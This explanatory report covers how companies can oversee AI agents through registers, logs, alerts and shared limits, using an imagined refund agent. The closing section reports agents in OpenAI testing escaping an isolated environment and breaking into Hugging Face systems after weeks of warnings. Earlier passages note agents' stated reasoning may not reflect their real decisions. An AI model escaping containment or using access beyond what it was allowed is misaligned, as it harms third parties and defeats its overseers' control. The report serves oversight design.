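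MAS's final guidelines let institutions use existing structures instead of a dedicated committee, provided those structures give adequate oversight and coordination between functions. The November 2025 draft had proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for institutions with material AI risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. The expectations on oversight and inventories apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls apply a year later. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so its position on who should control them may change.

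The EU AI Act is the most specific about what the responsible people need. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't specify which employee should decide to suspend use. These duties are among the high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

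As Goujon notes, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on whether it uses agents. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't qualify, but an agent that ranks job applicants, such as the ones X0PA sells, probably would, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. A recruiter who supervises such an agent but needs a manager's permission to overrule its ranking would arguably lack the authority that Article 26 requires.

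## What each function needs to see

The service desk supervisor has the right to stop the refund agent on suspicion, but she can use that right only if she can see signs of a problem. Visibility means people can learn what an agent is allowed to do, what it is doing and what it did, in time to act and in a form they can use.

Logging alone doesn't give every function visibility. If the refund agent writes 40 log lines for each of 1,000 daily claims, it produces 40,000 lines a day. An engineer can search them, but the supervisor may not have access to the system that stores them, and she might not understand an entry such as "504 gateway timeout".

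In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They had regulators and the public in mind as well as companies. They assessed three measures: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and activity logs for later investigation. An identifier could come with an "agent card" that, much like an agent record, lists details such as the agent's goals, its permissions and the people behind it. They presented these measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

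*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents are in some ways easier to track than human workers, because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically. However, traditional monitoring still can't keep up with their speed and scale.

### The agent register

An agent register is an organisation's central list of its agent records. It shows which agents exist, who owns each one and what each may do. If the product manager for returns leaves the retailer, the register shows that the refund agent needs a new owner. If engineers find a flaw in a model, they can look up every agent that runs on it. A register also helps prevent what IMDA calls "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without anyone managing them as a whole.

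Few organisations seem to have such a list. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran with Strata, a vendor, only 21% kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, that survey had 418 respondents and was commissioned by Token Security, also a vendor. The 82% is also hard to interpret, since a company that searches harder for unknown agents will probably find more of them.

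ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, security and related fields and concluded that organisations are deploying AI faster than they can govern it. But the poll covers AI in general. There seems to be no figure on agent registers from a survey independent of vendors, so the 21% is a rough indication at best.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes a much fuller system, which the company's IT department uses for agents that employees build. Microsoft is describing its own system, and it sells such tools, including Agent 365, which has its own registry of agents.

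Professional developers at Microsoft register each new agent in a catalogue that checks its data against company policies, and the company expects the agent to comply within 14 days. Microsoft tracks how many agents comply and how long teams take to fix those that don't. When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes that person's own agents, while teams must confirm they are still accountable for theirs. Agents that only retrieve information need no review because they rely on existing document permissions.

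According to Microsoft, agents tend to fall out of compliance when the company introduces new policies, metrics or deadlines. An agent that nobody has changed can therefore still need a new entry. The company claims to prevent most violations before they occur, but it doesn't publish the number of agents, the share that comply or the time teams take to fix problems. It says it is just beginning to track what its agents achieve.

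### The 14.5% figure

Without a register, compliance might try to learn an agent's limits by reading its instructions. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports that only 14.5% of 2,303 agent instruction files specify "governance and security constraints", which suggests that this would rarely work, although the study behind that figure measured something narrower.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 files that tell coding agents how to build, test and write code for 1,925 open-source projects. The researchers labelled a sample of 332 files by hand, using 16 categories, none of which was "governance". They found security instructions in 49 files, or 14.8%, although the study's abstract gives 14.5%. The security category covers good practice for the software being developed. One example explains who can reach a program's services, but does not limit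 the agent writing the code.

The figure therefore doesn't show how many files restrict what an agent may do. It also doesn't show that the other projects neglect security, since Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues note that developers may rely on code review or automatic scanners. It is weak evidence about companies' refund agents, whose firmest limits should be in the payment system anyway.

The study found that developers had revised 67% of the files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more than once, and the median gap between revisions was about a day. A copy of the agent's instructions in the retailer's register could be out of date by the end of the week, so a link to the current version would be safer. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also recommend that a named owner approve changes to the most important sections.

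### Activity logs and approval records

IMDA advises organisations to decide what they want activity logs for, then prioritise high-risk activities such as payments. It also recommends monitoring several layers, including the conversation, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. Suppose a customer asks for a $34 refund and receives $43. The payment log alone shows an ordinary refund. An engineer who can also see the conversation and the tool call can tell that the customer wrote $34 and the model swapped the digits.

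The log should include actions the system blocked, since an agent that tries ten times to change a customer's bank details has a problem even if it never succeeds. IMDA also wants organisations to make sure nobody can delete records of failures.

An approval record should state who gave each approval, when, for which version of the agent and with what information. If a clerk approved a $340 refund because the request left out the warehouse record, the retailer needs to fix the request, and retraining the clerk would achieve little. The record should also cover changes to the agent's limits.

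It makes sense to have these records in place before giving an agent more users or tools. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first limited its coding agents to its own staff and non-critical systems. During that phase, it began setting up central logging and monitoring for a wider release, according to IMDA's case study.

### Four views of the refund agent

Giving every function the same screen would be simple, but most of it would be irrelevant to most of them. The retailer could instead build four views from the same records:

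| Function | What its view contains | How soon its people need it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claims settled, claims refused, complaints, and customers who come back about the same claim | Weekly |
| Engineering | Failed tool calls, repeated calls, response times, and the version of the model and instructions | Within minutes |
| Operations | Claims waiting for a clerk, the age of the oldest, unusual cases, and payments that don't reconcile | Throughout the day |
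| Compliance | Broken rules, blocked actions, approvals, and changes to limits | The same day for a breach, monthly for patterns |

A view can mislead people who see only that view. Suppose a customer claims $45 for a faulty kettle. The agent accepts the claim and calls the payment tool. The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent calls the tool again ten seconds later and the customer receives $90.

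| Function | How the case appears |
|---|---|
| Product | Claim settled in three minutes without staff; the customer gave five stars |
| Engineering | One payment call timed out, and the second succeeded |
| Operations | The day's payments exceed the settled claims by $45 |
| Compliance | One decision to refund $45, two payments, $90 in total |

Product sees a success, and complaints won't correct that, because few customers complain about being overpaid. Engineering sees an error that the agent recovered from. Operations knows that money is missing but not why. Compliance can see the breach only because its view adds up the payments for each case. If it checked each payment separately against the $50 limit, both would look acceptable.

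The four views need a common case number so that the supervisor can trace the missing $45 to a case and the engineer can find the timeout in that case within minutes. Otherwise, they would have to compare times and amounts across 900 small refunds. If 2% of those refunds failed this way, the retailer would make 18 duplicate payments a day, costing $450 at an average of $25 each.

The log also has to show that the agent made both payments, which is impossible if the agent shares the service desk's account. This problem may be common. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of the organizations surveyed couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. However, the vendor Aembit appears to have commissioned that survey too, judging by Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026).

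### Alerts, and too many of them

Nobody can watch 1,000 claims a day live, so live monitoring relies on software that alerts someone when activity crosses a threshold. IMDA's examples include an attempt at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require pausing the agent until a person has looked at the alert.

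| Threshold | Who gets the alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A second payment on the same case | Operations and engineering | Hold the payment |
| Ten payment timeouts in five minutes | The engineer on call | Pause all payments |
| One attempt to change a customer's bank details | Security and compliance | Block the change and pause the agent |
| Refusals 20% above last month's average | Product and compliance | Discuss at the weekly review |

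Chan and colleagues expect real-time monitoring to work best for clear rules, because the software has to decide immediately. The first three alerts apply such rules. Patterns such as unfair treatment are better left to compliance's reviews of finished cases.

Alerts for "suspicious" behaviour are much less precise. Suppose nine of the 900 small refunds are wrong each day, and a detector flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct ones. That makes about 53 alerts, of which 45 are false. Checking them at five minutes each takes nearly four and a half hours, and a clerk who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven may stop looking closely. A stricter detector might flag five of the wrong refunds and 1% of the correct ones. The clerk would have only 14 alerts to check, but four wrong refunds would go unnoticed instead of one.

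Product, operations and compliance should choose between these settings together, since the choice trades staff time against losses. Engineering can adjust the detector but has no special knowledge of how many bad refunds the retailer should tolerate. (People can also see a good warning and fail to act on it, which better thresholds won't fix.)

### Agents that the company cannot inspect

IMDA warns that companies that buy an agent may struggle to find out what information it relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data.

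MSD limits the risk by keeping each vendor's agents on that vendor's platform by default. Its 75,000 employees use software from many vendors, and much of it now includes agents. According to IMDA's case study, each vendor may have tested its agent within its own product, but probably not every action the agent could take in another company's system. Under this default, an agent in a sales application could update sales records there but couldn't edit a file in MSD's research database.

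Containment limits the damage but doesn't improve visibility inside the vendor's platform, where the agent could still corrupt every sales record. It also rules out some of the most useful work, such as moving information between systems. The case study doesn't report how many exceptions MSD has allowed or whether the boundary has stopped any harmful action.

A company can still record what happens in its own systems. Chan and colleagues point out that the provider of a tool can see the requests that agents send to it. If the retailer bought its refund agent, its payment system could still log every payment request, whatever the vendor disclosed. The retailer could then detect the duplicate kettle refund, though perhaps not explain it.

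### Who may read the logs

The refund agent's logs contain addresses, photographs of people's homes and whatever else customers write, so letting all four functions read everything would create a privacy risk. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. Records can identify people, omit their identities or appear only as totals. A party might read all of them, search them through approved queries, or request particular ones and give a reason.

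For the refund agent, product could usually work with totals, and engineering with tool calls that omit names. Operations needs names for the cases it handles. Compliance could start with totals and request full records when it investigates a complaint. An engineer may need the customer's exact words to reproduce a fault, so the retailer should have a quick way to grant access to a single case and record who used it.

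Some problems can be handled without storing conversations. Software can block a message containing a card number without keeping a copy. This matters to businesses that don't want a model provider to store their confidential data. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud providers offered certain customers a service without logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A retailer using such a service would need its own records to answer a customer who disputes a refusal two weeks later.

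Protecting records from deletion can conflict with data protection law, which may require a company to erase personal data. The retailer could store the customer's messages separately from the payment record and delete the messages sooner, but it would lose some ability to investigate old cases.

Approval records also contain information about employees, such as how long each clerk takes to decide. Staff may reasonably object if a tool for checking the agent becomes a way to rank them. Operations and compliance should agree on who can see individual clerks' figures before collecting them.

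### The agent's stated reasons

Many agents produce text that describes their reasoning, but IMDA cautions that this text may not faithfully explain their actions. This weakens audits like those at Dayos, because the recorded reasoning could look sound even if something else produced the decision.

An agent's logged reasoning can help engineers find faults. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested whether a computer-use agent would leave irrelevant personal details out of applications for social assistance. The agent included them in a significant number of cases. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that the application had to contain everything it had received. IMDA reports that this information could help developers write more specific instructions. The stated reason may not be the real cause, but developers could test it by changing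 the instructions and running the same cases again.

Compliance should be similarly cautious if the refund agent's log gives "outside the returns period" as the reason for a refusal. The team can check the dates, then have engineering submit the same claim to a test copy of the agent several times, changing only the customer's name or the quality of the English. If the agent refuses some versions and pays others, the retailer shouldn't give a regulator the logged reason as the full explanation.

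## Whether shared structures improve coordination

Agent records, risk tiers, decision tables and shared logs take staff time to set up and keep current. One argument for them is that they help functions coordinate, so that their choices about an agent fit together. The signs of poor coordination are limits that don't match, changes held up waiting for an answer, and work redone after a late objection. An agent can still cause harm when functions coordinate well, because all four can agree on a bad refund limit.

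The argument has three premises:

1. Each function knows things about the agent that the others don't.
2. The agent acts between the functions' meetings, so they have to settle beforehand how their knowledge applies to it.
3. A shared written structure conveys that knowledge more reliably than separate consultations.

If all three are true, functions that share a structure should coordinate better than functions that consult each other one at a time.

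Shared structures are appealing partly because they can reduce the number of links needed between functions. Linking every pair of n functions takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while linking each function to a common record takes n.

| Functions | Pairs that might need to talk | Links to a common record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (product, engineering, operations, compliance) | 6 | 4 |
| 5 (with security) | 10 | 5 |
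| 6 (with security and finance) | 15 | 6 |

This count overstates the advantage of a shared record, because some pairs of functions have little to discuss and each link to the record involves both writing and reading. If engineering adds a tool to the refund agent, it can explain the change to each of the three other functions or write one entry in the record. The entry saves engineering two explanations, but the other functions still have to read and understand it.

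Consistency is a better reason to keep a record. If each explanation has a 10% chance of leaving the listener with the wrong refund limit, three separate explanations have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of leaving at least one function with the wrong limit. If engineering instead writes a single entry with the same 10% chance of error, and everyone reads it correctly, the chance falls to 10%. But when the entry is wrong, all three functions have the same wrong limit, so comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

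### Dependencies and boundary objects

Two older theories help to explain when a shared record should work. In 1994, Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. The refund agent creates several such dependencies. For example, the number of clerks the service desk needs depends on the threshold above which the agent passes claims to a clerk. If product lowers that threshold from $50 to $30, and 300 of the day's 900 small claims are for between $30 and $50, clerks get another 15 hours of work a day at three minutes a claim.

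On this theory, a record helps if it covers a real dependency and the people who depend on it learn about changes in time. The correct new threshold does little for the service desk supervisor if she first reads it a week after the change. The retailer could list beside each field the functions that rely on it, and notify them before a change takes effect.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the concept of "boundary objects" in a 1989 study of a natural history museum where amateur collectors and professional scientists worked together. A boundary object is a shared item that different groups read for their own purposes. An agent record could be one, because each group can use it without learning the others' jobs. For example, an engineer reads "up to $50 per refund" as a value to configure, the service desk supervisor reads it as a forecast of her queue, and a compliance officer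 reads it as a commitment to compare with policy.

This theory predicts that a record will fail if it suits only one group. If engineering designed a form with 60 technical fields, operations would probably stop reading it. The theory also predicts that people can cooperate without agreeing on everything. This is useful but risky, because a vague entry lets people sign without noticing that they disagree. Malone and Crowston's definition supports being precise wherever one function's work depends on another's. It makes sense to be exact about amounts, access rights and names, and less exact about the agent's purpose.

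Neither theory was about AI agents, and neither predicts how large the benefit would be.

### Six interviews in German agencies

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined how government departments oversee digital projects and whether those methods would suit AI agents. They interviewed six officials in six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). All six officials came from a certificate course on AI that the first author coordinated.

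In these agencies, well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they could veto projects. Only one official mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority.

Project teams consulted these units when an event required it, such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data, a move from proof of concept to internal prototype, or a new feature. People did not generally think of oversight as continuing after approval. If the retailer worked this way, compliance might look at the refund agent six times in a year when it handled 365,000 claims.

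The officials often described their dealings with compliance units as adversarial. Compliance staff rarely took part in development, so teams frequently had to redefine a project in slow rounds before getting approval. Some officials reported "self-censorship", and some projects shrank before the compliance units had seen them.

These early cuts are hard to interpret. Suppose the retailer's product manager removes photographs of customers' homes from the refund agent's design because she expects compliance to object to storing them. Compliance might have refused, or it might have accepted the photographs if the retailer deleted them after a week. Nobody finds out, and the project is recorded as having passed approval without difficulty.

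Officials who had worked in less hierarchical ways reported more successful projects and smoother oversight. Some described steering teams in which experts from several functions, including governance, helped manage a project. Others described informal networks of AI specialists from different units. One official credited such structures with "unlocking the potential" of many projects.

Schmitz and colleagues propose coordinating oversight centrally while sharing responsibility among departments. Specialist departments could still test agents before launch and audit them occasionally. The departments whose work an agent affects would handle much of the daily oversight, because agents produce events too often for a separate unit to discuss each one. Some central oversight would remain, partly because an agent may influence the judgement of the staff who work with it and oversee it.

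Another finding complicates the proposal. Officials said that staff outside "digital" units tended to have few digital skills and heavy workloads, and that they saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. Distributing responsibility would give these staff more oversight work when they already have little time for it. An agency would have to train them and reduce their other work, or they might not carry out the new duties.

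Six interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and "some officials" could mean two people. Officials who take a course on AI may be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. Nobody measured whether the projects with steering teams did better, and agencies may have given such teams to projects that already had strong support. The findings describe digital projects in general, so the conclusions about agents are largely extrapolated. Schmitz and colleagues seem too generous in calling their evidence strong, although they acknowledge the small sample and caution against applying the results directly to other countries.

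Still, the study bears on all three premises. It supports the premise that knowledge is divided. In one of its examples, an agent that answers customers' questions needs the IT department, customer service and the unit that controls the data. But a developer who uses a coding agent on her own project may have most of the relevant knowledge herself, in which case a record shared by four functions would add little.

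The study also supports the idea that agents act too often to be governed by occasional meetings. The refund agent handles 7,000 claims between weekly meetings. But the functions can't settle everything beforehand, because some knowledge comes only from running the agent. For example, nobody may think of a melting phone charger until a customer mentions one. The functions can at least agree in advance who will decide what to do when something unexpected happens.

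The evidence is weakest for the idea that written records work better than consultation. The officials had good experiences with steering teams, but those teams bring people together to talk, which a written record is supposed to make less necessary. The officials' experiences therefore support closer cooperation, but not necessarily a written structure.

### The Team Agent study

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied whole teams that shared an agent called Team Agent. It joined a team's chats, documents and bug-tracking system, and could act without being asked. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams: 11 software engineers, three program managers, two research scientists and a product manager.

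The people in the study shared an agent, a chat and a set of documents, but they did not come to understand the agent in the same way. Some considered Team Agent a tool, while others treated it as a colleague, and one team gave it a name. It was also unclear who could direct it, and one participant compared it to an intern with nine people giving it instructions. The study is about a shared agent, not a shared record, and no interviewee had a compliance or operations role.

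Written settings did not always help. Team Agent was allowed to start private conversations only with people on a list that each team controlled, and those people were supposed to have agreed. One participant nevertheless complained about private messages and did not remember anyone on the team accepting them. Qadri and colleagues conclude that such safeguards depend on how a team's administrator explains and configures them.

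Shared documents caused trouble too, because Team Agent treated every file as equally current. One participant said it cited notes as if they were "the law of the land". In another team, it mistook differences between document versions for contradictions and left a series of comments that took up part of the morning for several developers. The developers knew that documents go through versions, but the agent had no reliable way to tell which ones still applied. The retailer could avoid a similar problem by marking which version of its returns policy is in force and removing the refund agent's access to the others.

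Some rules are hard to write down. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder, and Team Agent shared the link when a colleague asked about it. The agent had permission to open the file, but a person would probably have realised that the poster wasn't ready. Another participant said that even engineers could not always tell which information they should share widely. A record can show who has access to a file, but it can't easily cover every situation in which using that access would be a mistake.

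An agent's behaviour can also stop matching its record when people give it instructions in ordinary conversation. One participant had asked Team Agent to respond less often and couldn't tell where it had stored that instruction. If service desk clerks could adjust the refund agent in the same way, three of them might give it different instructions while its record stayed the same. The retailer would need to block such changes or record them automatically.

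Sharing information did sometimes help. A technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document, and it found one that a colleague had posted in the chat a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved it. The team already had the information but needed a better way to find it.

These accounts come from one company, and the agent's developers helped write the paper. Separate researchers chose the participants and ran and analysed the interviews. They looked for people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews don't show how common each problem was. Four of the 17 participants had used the agent for only a week.

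### Outside approval and software delivery

Surveys of software teams have much larger samples but ask a narrower question. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) examined whether formal approval of software changes was associated with better delivery. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

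DORA's explanation, which its data supported, is that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release changes less often and in larger batches. Larger batches are riskier. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a fault, a release with one change has a 2% chance of failing, while a release with 20 changes has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the larger release fails, engineers have to search 20 changes for the cause.

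These results are seven years old and predate organisations' use of AI agents. They are also associations. DORA points out that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so poor performance may have led to the boards as well as resulted from them. Delivery performance also includes speed, so an approval that takes a week will lower it almost by definition. The survey did not measure whether compliance or operations found it easier to work with engineering.

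One result from the same survey favours shared rules. Respondents with a clear process for approving changes were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, which DORA calls "elite". A process counted as clear if respondents knew the steps from submission to acceptance and were confident of getting through them in good time. Respondents may have been confident simply because their process was fast, which complicates the result.

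Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* similarly associates the most effective change management with automated testing, less rigid and less manual approval, and more opportunity for employees to influence the process. Both companies sell automation software, so they had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. In organisations with a clear and well-communicated position on AI, using it was associated with larger gains in individual effectiveness and organisational performance. It was also associated with less friction at work in these organisations, though on average it made no difference to friction. In interviews, developers often said they didn't know their organisation's position. DORA expects that, as a result, some will use AI less than they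 could and others will use it in ways they shouldn't.

This is the best evidence in these surveys for telling people the rules in advance, but the measure covers more than clarity. It combines whether people feel that the organisation expects them to use AI, whether it supports experiments, whether they know which tools it permits, and whether its policy applies to them. An organisation with a clear ban on AI would score badly on the first two, so the benefit may come partly from encouragement. DORA also cautions that its estimates are comparisons between people and don't establish cause and effect.

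Removing approvals isn't enough. In the 2025 survey, AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more failed releases and unplanned repairs. Google Cloud (2025), DORA's parent organisation, attributes such instability to teams making more changes without strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. Testing and change approval also become bottlenecks when developers produce code faster, according to DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI, as described in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」* (2026), a Japanese trade article. An approval process that handled 10 changes a week may fail when the same team submits 40.

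### Rules agreed in advance

A defender of shared structures can reply that DORA's criticism applies to people outside the team who approve changes one at a time. With an agent record or a risk tier, the functions agree on a rule once, and the team works within it without asking again.

DORA's recommendations resemble this. A colleague on the same team reviews each change, and software blocks any change that exceeds an agreed threshold, such as a limit on computing costs. The approval board would stop checking individual changes and instead keep teams informed about each other's work and help decide business questions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth the risk. DORA also warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less time for the dangerous ones.

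Agreeing on limits in advance could save the retailer a lot of staff time. Suppose it makes ten changes a month to the refund agent, and someone from each of four functions spends 15 minutes on each change. That takes ten staff hours a month. If the four instead hold three two-hour meetings to agree on limits, they spend 24 staff hours at the start. If only one change in ten then falls outside the limits, approvals take one hour a month, which saves nine. During the third month, the total time saved exceeds the time spent in the meetings.

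But if the limits need rewriting every two months, each round of meetings takes 24 hours and saves only 18. This could happen with an agent whose model, tools and customers keep changing. Standing rules work better for the stable parts of an agent's work, such as the maximum payment, than for parts the team is still learning about.

Somebody also has to decide whether a change falls within the rules. An engineer may wrongly think a new tool is covered, and under standing rules nobody else would check it before it went live. Software can help by automatically enforcing limits on amounts and access rights. For other changes, the retailer could have someone from another function review a small sample each month.

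Sometimes it is better to remove the need for coordination. DORA found benefits in loosely coupled systems, where a team can test and change its own part without approval or support from others. In the earlier example, one number controlled both the largest refund the agent could pay and the size of the service desk's queue. If engineering split this number into two settings, operations could send more claims to clerks on a quiet day without changing the payment limit, and the functions would have one less thing to agree on.

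### Signing without agreeing

A complete record doesn't prove that people understand each other. Suppose the refund agent's record states that "a clerk approves claims over $50". All four functions sign it, but they might have different ideas of what the clerk does:

| Function | What its people might expect |
|---|---|
| Product | The clerk confirms the agent's decision within a few minutes |
| Engineering | The software waits for a click before it calls the payment tool |
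| Operations | The clerk checks the order and the warehouse record, but not the returns policy |
| Compliance | The clerk decides the claim independently and could explain the decision to a regulator |

The software can satisfy engineering's reading of the record but not compliance's. A longer record might clear up this misunderstanding, but people are less likely to read it, and each added sentence could be misunderstood too.

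The retailer could test for shared understanding by describing five unusual claims to each function separately and asking what the agent should do, what the clerk should do, and who would have the final say. One claim might come from a customer who wants a third $40 refund in a week. If the four functions' answers match, the record is probably working; otherwise, the functions have found a disagreement before a customer does. The exercise would take perhaps an hour, and repeating it after a few months would show whether new staff understand the rules too.

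This would also test the coordination argument more fairly than counting completed records. A company with several similar agents could introduce shared records for a random half of them, then compare the answers, the waiting times and the number of mismatched limits between the two halves. None of the studies above made this comparison.

### When several functions are responsible

Sharing responsibility can make each person less likely to act. In the Team Agent study, one participant described a "bystander effect". When the agent replied to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing, even though the reply hadn't helped.

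The same thing could happen with the retailer's alerts. A second payment on one case alerts both operations and engineering. Suppose each function would respond to 90% of these alerts if it alone were responsible, but only 60% if it thought the other might respond. If they act independently, the chance that neither responds is 16% (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10% when only one function is alerted. The retailer can still inform both, but it should name one person who has to respond.

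Perforce (2026), a software vendor, surveyed 820 technology professionals and reported that oversight of compliance was split between several functions. Only 39% had full automated audit trails. The survey announcement doesn't compare organisations that split oversight with those that don't, so it doesn't show whether splitting it is a mistake. But without a good audit trail, it would be hard to work out afterwards which function should have acted.

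People may also leave responsibility to the AI itself. Ricardo Alvarez of the retailer Coppel told a panel covered by TechTarget that employees who ask AI by default may give up their part in an organisation's decisions. Akira Bell of Mathematica said she hadn't seen this among her colleagues, many of whom have PhDs, because the firm values expertise. These are impressions from two companies, but they suggest that a named owner also needs enough knowledge and time to question the agent.

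### Why Mathematica stopped saying "governance"

Shared structures can't coordinate people who avoid them. According to TechTarget, Mathematica stopped using the word "governance" internally because of the resistance and workarounds Bell described. The firm turned its governance framework into an "enablement" framework, meant to build trust and encourage people to work within it.

The reason is plausible, and it fits the German officials' accounts of cutting projects before review. In both cases, people changed their behaviour because they expected a refusal. If an "enablement" meeting is less intimidating, a product manager may bring an idea to compliance earlier, when it is easier to change. The other functions would then learn about the agent while they could still influence its design.

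However, staff will soon feel about "enablement" as they did about "governance" if they still have to fill in the same form and wait three weeks for an answer. A friendlier name could also make compliance reluctant to refuse a dangerous request. The article credits the change with avoiding the negative associations of "governance" but gives no figures on whether workarounds became less common. Mathematica could find out by comparing how many unregistered AI tools it discovered before and after the change, provided it searched equally hard both times.

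## Whether shared checkpoints limit harm after launch

The four functions could agree on every field of the refund agent's record and still see the agent go wrong three months later, because they approved it for the conditions at the time. The second argument for shared structures is that checkpoints after launch limit the harm when this happens. It has three premises:

1. Agents and their surroundings change after approval, so some problems appear only later.
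2. Someone will notice a warning before most of the harm has happened.
3. That person can limit the harm if they know the agreed limits and can reach someone entitled to stop the agent.

For a fault that does damage at a steady rate, the argument comes down to time:

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to recognise the problem + time to reach someone who can stop the agent + time to stop it)

Logs and alerts shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Agreed limits shorten the time it takes to decide that it is a fault, and a named contact shortens the time it takes to find someone who can stop the agent. If the refund agent pays every small refund twice, the retailer can lose up to $4,500 an hour. Suppose a clerk takes one hour to notice, two to decide that it is a fault and four to find someone who can stop the agent, and stopping it takes another half an hour. The retailer loses up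 to $33,750 over those 7.5 hours. If a written limit and a phone number cut the deciding and the finding to 15 minutes each, the total falls to two hours and the loss to at most $9,000.

Some harm happens all at once, though. If an agent emails 10,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, stopping it a minute later changes very little, and only controls that act beforehand would have helped.

### Reviewing changes after launch

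The first premise is the easiest to accept, since an agent's behaviour can shift even if nobody edits it. For example, a courier might rename its delivery statuses, so that the refund agent misreads "returned to depot" as "returned by customer". Change review repeats some of the pre-launch checks, and four kinds of event can trigger it: an edit to the agent, a change in its surroundings, a warning, or the passing of time, as when the refund agent's permissions lapse after 90 days.

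The retailer could expand IMDA's division between minor and material changes into a fuller set of classes:

| Change | Review | Who hears about it | The agent in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording in refusal messages | Engineering tests it on past claims | Operations | Keeps running |
| The courier renames its delivery statuses | Engineering and operations check recent refunds | Product and compliance | Sends claims that depend on the courier to a clerk |
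| A new version of the model | Engineering retests the agent, and compliance compares error rates | All four functions and security | Keeps using the old version |
| A limit rises from $50 to $75 | Everyone named in the decision table approves | All four functions and finance | Keeps the $50 limit |
| Several customers receive double refunds | Engineering finds the cause, and operations lists the affected customers | All four functions | Makes no payments |

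The notice should include the warning signs and whom to call about them. A service desk supervisor can do more with "Refusals may rise slightly, so call engineering if they double" than with "We updated the model on Tuesday."

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes that banks make it harder for an agent to gain authority than to lose it. No agent would gain authority automatically, however good its record. An increase would need documented human approval, evidence from stress tests, a time limit and a way to reverse it, plus independent validation if the stakes were material. The agent would also need recertification. A violation, a drift in behaviour or repeated attempts to exceed its limits could lead to immediate downgrade or suspension.

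### Stopping and restarting an agent

Someone with the right to stop an agent may not need to shut it down completely. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe a graduated response that starts with closer monitoring, then reduces the agent's authority, isolates it, and finally shuts it down in a controlled way. Blocking the refund agent's payments while it continues to read orders and prepare cases would prevent further losses and still save the clerks some work.

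A stop has to reach everything the agent has started. Reid and colleagues warn that when a supervising agent stops, the agents it delegated work to may keep running unseen. They recommend passing a shutdown signal down to all of them and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Permission changes have to interrupt work in progress too. If security removes an agent's access to customer addresses at 2 p.m., but the agent last checked its permissions at 1:55, it might keep using the addresses.

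Stopping the agent also leaves unfinished cases. Some customers will have received a message promising a refund but not the money, so operations needs a list of them. Engineering should save the logs and settings before repairing anything, because repairs may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Restarting deserves at least as much care. The retailer should first find out what caused the fault, test the repair, and check whether any other function saw something strange before the stop. It could restart with a $20 limit for a day, so that a second failure would cost less. The check with other functions is easy to skip when the repair seems to work, and a technology company had trouble with this in July 2026.

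### Eight weeks of warnings

That month, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The tests used research models without the safeguards of released products, and one of the models was never intended for release, so the tests are an imperfect parallel for an agent that serves customers. But the testing was routine, several teams helped oversee it, and people saw warnings long before the break-in.

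OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed agents using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert about unusual network activity to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, repaired the flaws it had found, and resumed tests on 7 July |
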